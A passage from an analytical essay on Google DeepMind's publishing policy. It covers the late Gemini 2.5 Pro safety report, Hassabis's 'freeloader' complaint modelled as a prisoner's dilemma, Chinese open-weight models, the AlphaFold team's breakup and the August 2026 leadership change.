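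That last request concerns the main point in dispute, which is whether a preview counts as a release. Google had first released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" and said the full technical report would come with the final version. If a preview doesn't count, Google was early with the short card and roughly on time with the long report. But the lawmakers had the better argument, because the public was already using the preview and needed to know its limits then, even though the passages of the pledges that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline.

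Google said it had done the tests before the release, though outsiders had no way to check. The late model card therefore doesn't prove that the company ignored Hassabis's 2023 advice to put safeguards in place first. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared the industry's attitude to bringing a car or plane to market quickly and looking into its safety later. OpenAI was also late, by weeks, with a report on its Deep Research model, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too thin.

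Hassabis's complaint about freeloaders can't excuse the delay either. Rivals learn little about how to build a model from a list of its safety tests and failures, and users and governments need that information most. A wish to hide a model's weaknesses would be a clearer reason to hold back such a report. The Financial Times's sources had described DeepMind as reluctant to reveal such weaknesses, though nobody has shown that this delayed the card.

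In a statement to Nolan, Google said it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, check its models for safety. In April, Google had not answered when Fortune asked whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It now said this model was "no exception", but did not name the other testers or say when any of the testing took place.

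## Hassabis's 2026 restatement, its logic, and the change of leadership

Hassabis returned to the subject in January 2026, nine months after the Financial Times reported DeepMind's embargo. Speaking to Semafor before a trip to the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said companies now keep more of their research private because "there's so much commercial pressure". Some work could no longer be released as openly, he said, "which is a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable".

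Hassabis mentioned a commercial motive only in passing in 2023, but it was the only reason he gave in the published 2026 quotation. He described the pressure as affecting the whole industry, although his own lab was reportedly among those holding papers back. Semafor's article does not quote him on freeloaders or nation states.

In a longer version of his answer that has circulated on an aggregator site, he adds that others used Google's open work without "contributing to the commons", which would repeat the 2023 complaint almost exactly. Semafor's article doesn't include that remark, so the quote is weak evidence without a recording or an official transcript.

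Semafor attributed the slowdown to a shortage of memory chips and the pullback in open research, and quoted Hassabis as saying "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". This fits his 2023 advice against moving fast. He has also been consistent in saying that publishing speeds up progress. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that Google had "published almost all of our innovations", and that "clearly that makes progress go faster".

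But secrecy is a wasteful way to slow down. If DeepMind had kept the Chinchilla result private, every other lab would have had to run similar experiments or go on building badly proportioned models. Universities usually can't afford to repeat the work as rich companies can, so secrecy slows them most, even though they are the least likely to build something dangerous. The delay also adds time for safety testing only if the labs choose to use it that way.

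### The free-rider argument

Hassabis's warning about "freeloaders" describes what economists call the free-rider problem. Anyone can read a published paper, so a lab benefits from its rivals' papers whether or not it publishes any itself. Publishing its own work helps those rivals catch up. A lab that acts only in its own interest will therefore read everything and publish nothing. If every lab does this, there are no new papers to read, and they are all worse off than when they all published.

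As an example with invented numbers, suppose two labs each have one finding. A lab that publishes its finding loses 2 points, and its rival gains 5.

| | Rival publishes | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab publishes** | Both gain 3 | Lab loses 2, rival gains 5 |
| **Lab withholds** | Lab gains 5, rival loses 2 | Both gain 0 |

If the rival publishes, the lab gets 3 by publishing and 5 by withholding. If the rival withholds, the lab loses 2 by publishing and loses nothing by withholding. Withholding is better by 2 either way, so both labs withhold and end up with 0, when each could have had 3 if both had published. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

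Hassabis himself used the term "prisoners' dilemma" at Stanford in May 2026, though about a different decision. In the transcript published by McDowell (2026), he says AI labs are in one because a lab that takes longer to make a product safe loses ground to one that just releases it. The selfish choice in that case is to release too soon, while with research papers it is to hold back. A lab could easily do both at once, rushing out its products while withholding the papers behind them.

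The example has only one round, but real labs deal with each other for years, which can keep them sharing. If each lab publishes until the other withholds, and then stops for good, a lab that cheats gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. A lab that keeps publishing gets 3 in every round. If *p* is the chance of another round, its expected total is 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*). That is at least 5 when *p* is 0.4 or more, so a 40% chance of another round is enough to keep two selfish labs publishing.

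Cheating is hard to spot, though, because outsiders don't know which papers a lab has finished but not published. If the rival needs one extra round to notice, the cheat collects 5 twice, and *p* has to be at least 0.63. Expecting the race to end soon also weakens the incentive to share. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was a few years away. A lab that believes this, and thinks the winner will take most of the prize, has little reason to protect a habit of sharing that may soon end anyway.

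Conditions were better when the field was small. Hassabis told Semafor there used to be "only a few dozen researchers working on AI properly", most of them good friends. People in a group like that know who contributes and expect to see each other again.

### When a freeloader does harm

So far the example has had no true freeloader, a lab that reads every paper and never intends to publish. If one joins two labs that are already sharing, and each of the two still loses only 2 in total by publishing, they still gain 3 each while the freeloader gains 10. They may find this unfair, but they would both be worse off if they stopped sharing.

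The result changes if a publisher loses another 2 for every competitor who reads its work. With one freeloader, each publisher loses 4 and gets 5, for a net gain of 1. With two freeloaders, each loses 6 and gets 5, so publishing no longer makes sense. The damage therefore depends on how many competitors read the papers. A student who reads them all but never publishes does Google no harm, as Brian Kihoon Lee's account of Google Brain also implied.

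Some evidence suggests that companies respond to competitors in this way. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer studied about 800,000 papers that companies published between 1980 and 2015. They used patent citations to see whether a company's own inventors or its rivals' had used the science. Companies did more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals did.

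This supports half of Hassabis's complaint. It suggests that companies mind when rivals use their work, but it doesn't show that they would mind less if those rivals published in return. The data also stop two years before the transformer paper, and patents are a rough guide to AI, where a competitor can copy a method from a paper without patenting anything. The study also suggests that a company may do less research if it can't keep rivals from using it, which would be a worse outcome than secrecy.

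Two publishing labs could shut out the freeloaders by trading findings privately. Hassabis's preferred way of building AGI was a bit like this. He told the Stanford audience that, if he had a magic wand, he would have built it in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best minds criticising each other's ideas. He thought this might have delayed AGI by ten years. Members would still have had scientific criticism from each other, but outsiders would have depended on them to decide what to release.

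### Objections to the argument

The example leaves out what a lab gains from its own papers. If a paper also brings in recruits and prestige worth 3, publishing leaves the lab 1 better off whatever its rival does, and there is no dilemma. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, like Lee, counted recruitment among the reasons companies publish. Such benefits were probably enough to keep Google publishing for years. The embargo suggests that by 2025 DeepMind thought the disadvantages of publishing certain papers had come to outweigh the benefits, which can happen without any change in how much other labs contribute.

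Lee's point that researchers take their knowledge with them when they quit also still holds. Staff at the top labs told Semafor's Reed Albergotti that people move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports, for example, that in a single week in June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and co-wrote the transformer paper, to OpenAI, and John Jumper of AlphaFold to Anthropic. Employees attributed the departures to aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich when those rivals went public, and did not mention publication rules.

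Albergotti's sources concluded that secrecy has little effect on progress. That may be true for the handful of companies that hire each other's staff, but a biology department or a small startup can't hire Shazeer to find out what he knows. Withholding papers therefore works almost backwards as a defence against freeloaders, because it shuts out the universities that publish everything they do, while Google's strongest competitors still learn a good deal from the researchers they hire.

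Google has also built on other people's research. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis estimated that about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI came from Google Brain, Google Research or DeepMind. If he is right, Google contributed far more than it took, but the estimate is his own and depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough. Attention, the technique at the centre of the transformer, had already appeared in translation research from Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, and Chinchilla began as a correction to an OpenAI paper.

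Bostrom's paper also contains a better argument for secrecy than the one about freeloaders. He thought openness would mostly do good in the short term, but that sharing code and scientific results could eventually make the race closer. A lab with a long lead has time to stop and make its system safe, while a lab that is only just ahead may lose if it pauses. On this view, DeepMind should protect its lead so that it has time to be cautious. That works only if the company would actually slow down, and in August 2026 Google's chief executive told DeepMind's staff that "we have to accelerate". Bostrom also thought that openness about safety measures was probably good in both the short and the long term, so his argument doesn't justify withholding studies of a model's weaknesses.

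### Whether the charge fits Chinese labs

If Hassabis had Chinese labs in mind when he mentioned nation states, the charge is even less credible now than it was in 2023. It was already doubtful then, because researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had released GLM-130B, a large language model, for download in 2022.

The clearest counterexample is R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. It had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek kept back its training data and much of its code, but outsiders could run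 the model and try the method themselves. Meanwhile, DeepMind was reportedly delaying its own strategic papers.

Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, released the weights of strong models in 2025. By August 2026, according to Nolan, some open Chinese models were outperforming Google's. Micah Hill-Smith, whose company Artificial Analysis tests AI models, placed models from one or two Chinese labs ahead of the strongest model Google had released by then. Google's engineers could download and study these open models, but Google did not release the weights of its own best models.

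This doesn't rule out two versions of the complaint. A government might use American papers for secret military work and publish none of it, even if its private companies publish theirs, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. American companies have also accused DeepSeek of training on their chatbots' answers, a practice called distillation. But a lab does that by using a commercial product, so publishing fewer papers wouldn't stop it.

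As Chinese labs release more, they look less like freeloaders, which answers Hassabis's complaint about reciprocity but adds to his other worry, misuse. Anyone can download an open model, including people who want to do harm. In his February 2025 interview with Axios, he asked how to stop bad actors turning general-purpose technology to harmful ends. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) reports that at Stanford he put much the same question to supporters of open-source AI, calling it the "bad actor problem".

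### AlphaFold as a gift and as a finished project

At the same event, Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, asked Hassabis why he had given AlphaFold away when it was probably worth a lot of money. Hassabis said it was "obviously the right thing to do". About three million researchers in 190 countries now use it, by his count, and no single organisation could have done all the work they have built on it.

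He also felt that DeepMind owed something to biologists. AlphaFold had learned from about 150,000 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, which biologists had worked out by experiment over 50 years and shared freely. "It only felt right to give back to that community," he said. The reasoning is the same as in his complaint about freeloaders, except that here DeepMind had benefited from others' work and had to contribute in return.

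According to The Stanford Daily, Hassabis thinks companies shouldn't commercialise the "fundamental science layer", and that the money is to be made further along, in drug discovery. That is a sensible principle, but DeepMind hasn't kept to it very well. AlphaFold 3 was fundamental science too, and DeepMind restricted it to protect Isomorphic Labs. The commercial harm from sharing is a better guide to what DeepMind gives away. The original AlphaFold was of little use to a company building a rival chatbot, and it brought DeepMind enormous prestige.

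Two months after the Stanford talk, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team over about a year. Most of the original authors had moved to other work, including Gemini, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Some had gone to Isomorphic, and almost a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors had left the company. A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), adds that Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler had spent part of the year on "Code Strike", a team set up to help Google catch up in AI programming, before leaving for Anthropic.

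Pushmeet Kohli, who runs DeepMind's science work, said its strategy for nine years had been to give each project one concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind was now also building general systems, powered by Gemini, to help scientists with many kinds of problem.

Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that scientists outside the company were not alarmed. AlphaFold had largely done the job DeepMind built it for, and outside researchers were already taking it further, which they could do because DeepMind had published so much of it. If the company had kept the structures and the code to itself, the research might have ended with the team.

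The new strategy may still reduce what DeepMind shares, even if the publication rules stay the same. A database of protein structures can be free to all because it isn't the product Google sells. A scientific assistant built on Gemini is much closer to that product, so papers about how it works are more likely to fall under the embargo.

### The changes of 5 August 2026

A week later, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would keep leading Isomorphic. Hassabis wrote that he was handing over day-to-day work to "focus on the big picture" now that AGI felt close. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down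 from Google DeepMind CEO role*, noted that Kavukcuoglu did not get the title of chief executive.

Jeff Dean left Google the same day, after 27 years, to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues. The company is a public benefit corporation, meaning its legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit, and Google is an investor. Dean told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. This is a striking reason for him to leave, because in 2023 he reportedly told Google's researchers that products would come before papers. But he was talking about scientific work in general and did not promise to publish more.

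So within a day, Google lost the executive who had introduced its 2023 rule, and the head of DeepMind during the embargo moved to an advisory role there. Kavukcuoglu now oversees both Gemini and frontier research, so he presumably has the main say over which papers come out. In a memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he put the "ambitious Gemini roadmap" first and called for "absolute intention and velocity". He also said that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed.

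Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the reshuffle moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and reduced the lab's independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. If the engineers are right, Google's commercial needs will probably have more influence on decisions about papers. Those needs were pressing, since Google had by then missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

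None of the memos mentions publication, and neither Google nor DeepMind appears to have announced new rules since. In September they opened a new outlet for their researchers' writing, the DeepMind Institute. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) described it as a forum that also includes outside researchers. Its early essays, some of them by Hassabis, cover economic policy, the testing of advanced models and why developers should keep an AI's written reasoning readable. The institute presents them as conversation starters rather than Google's official view. Sharing essays like these does Google little competitive harm, because a competitor can't use them to build a better model. The harder decisions are still about technical papers, and the embargo reported in 2025 presumably still applies to those.
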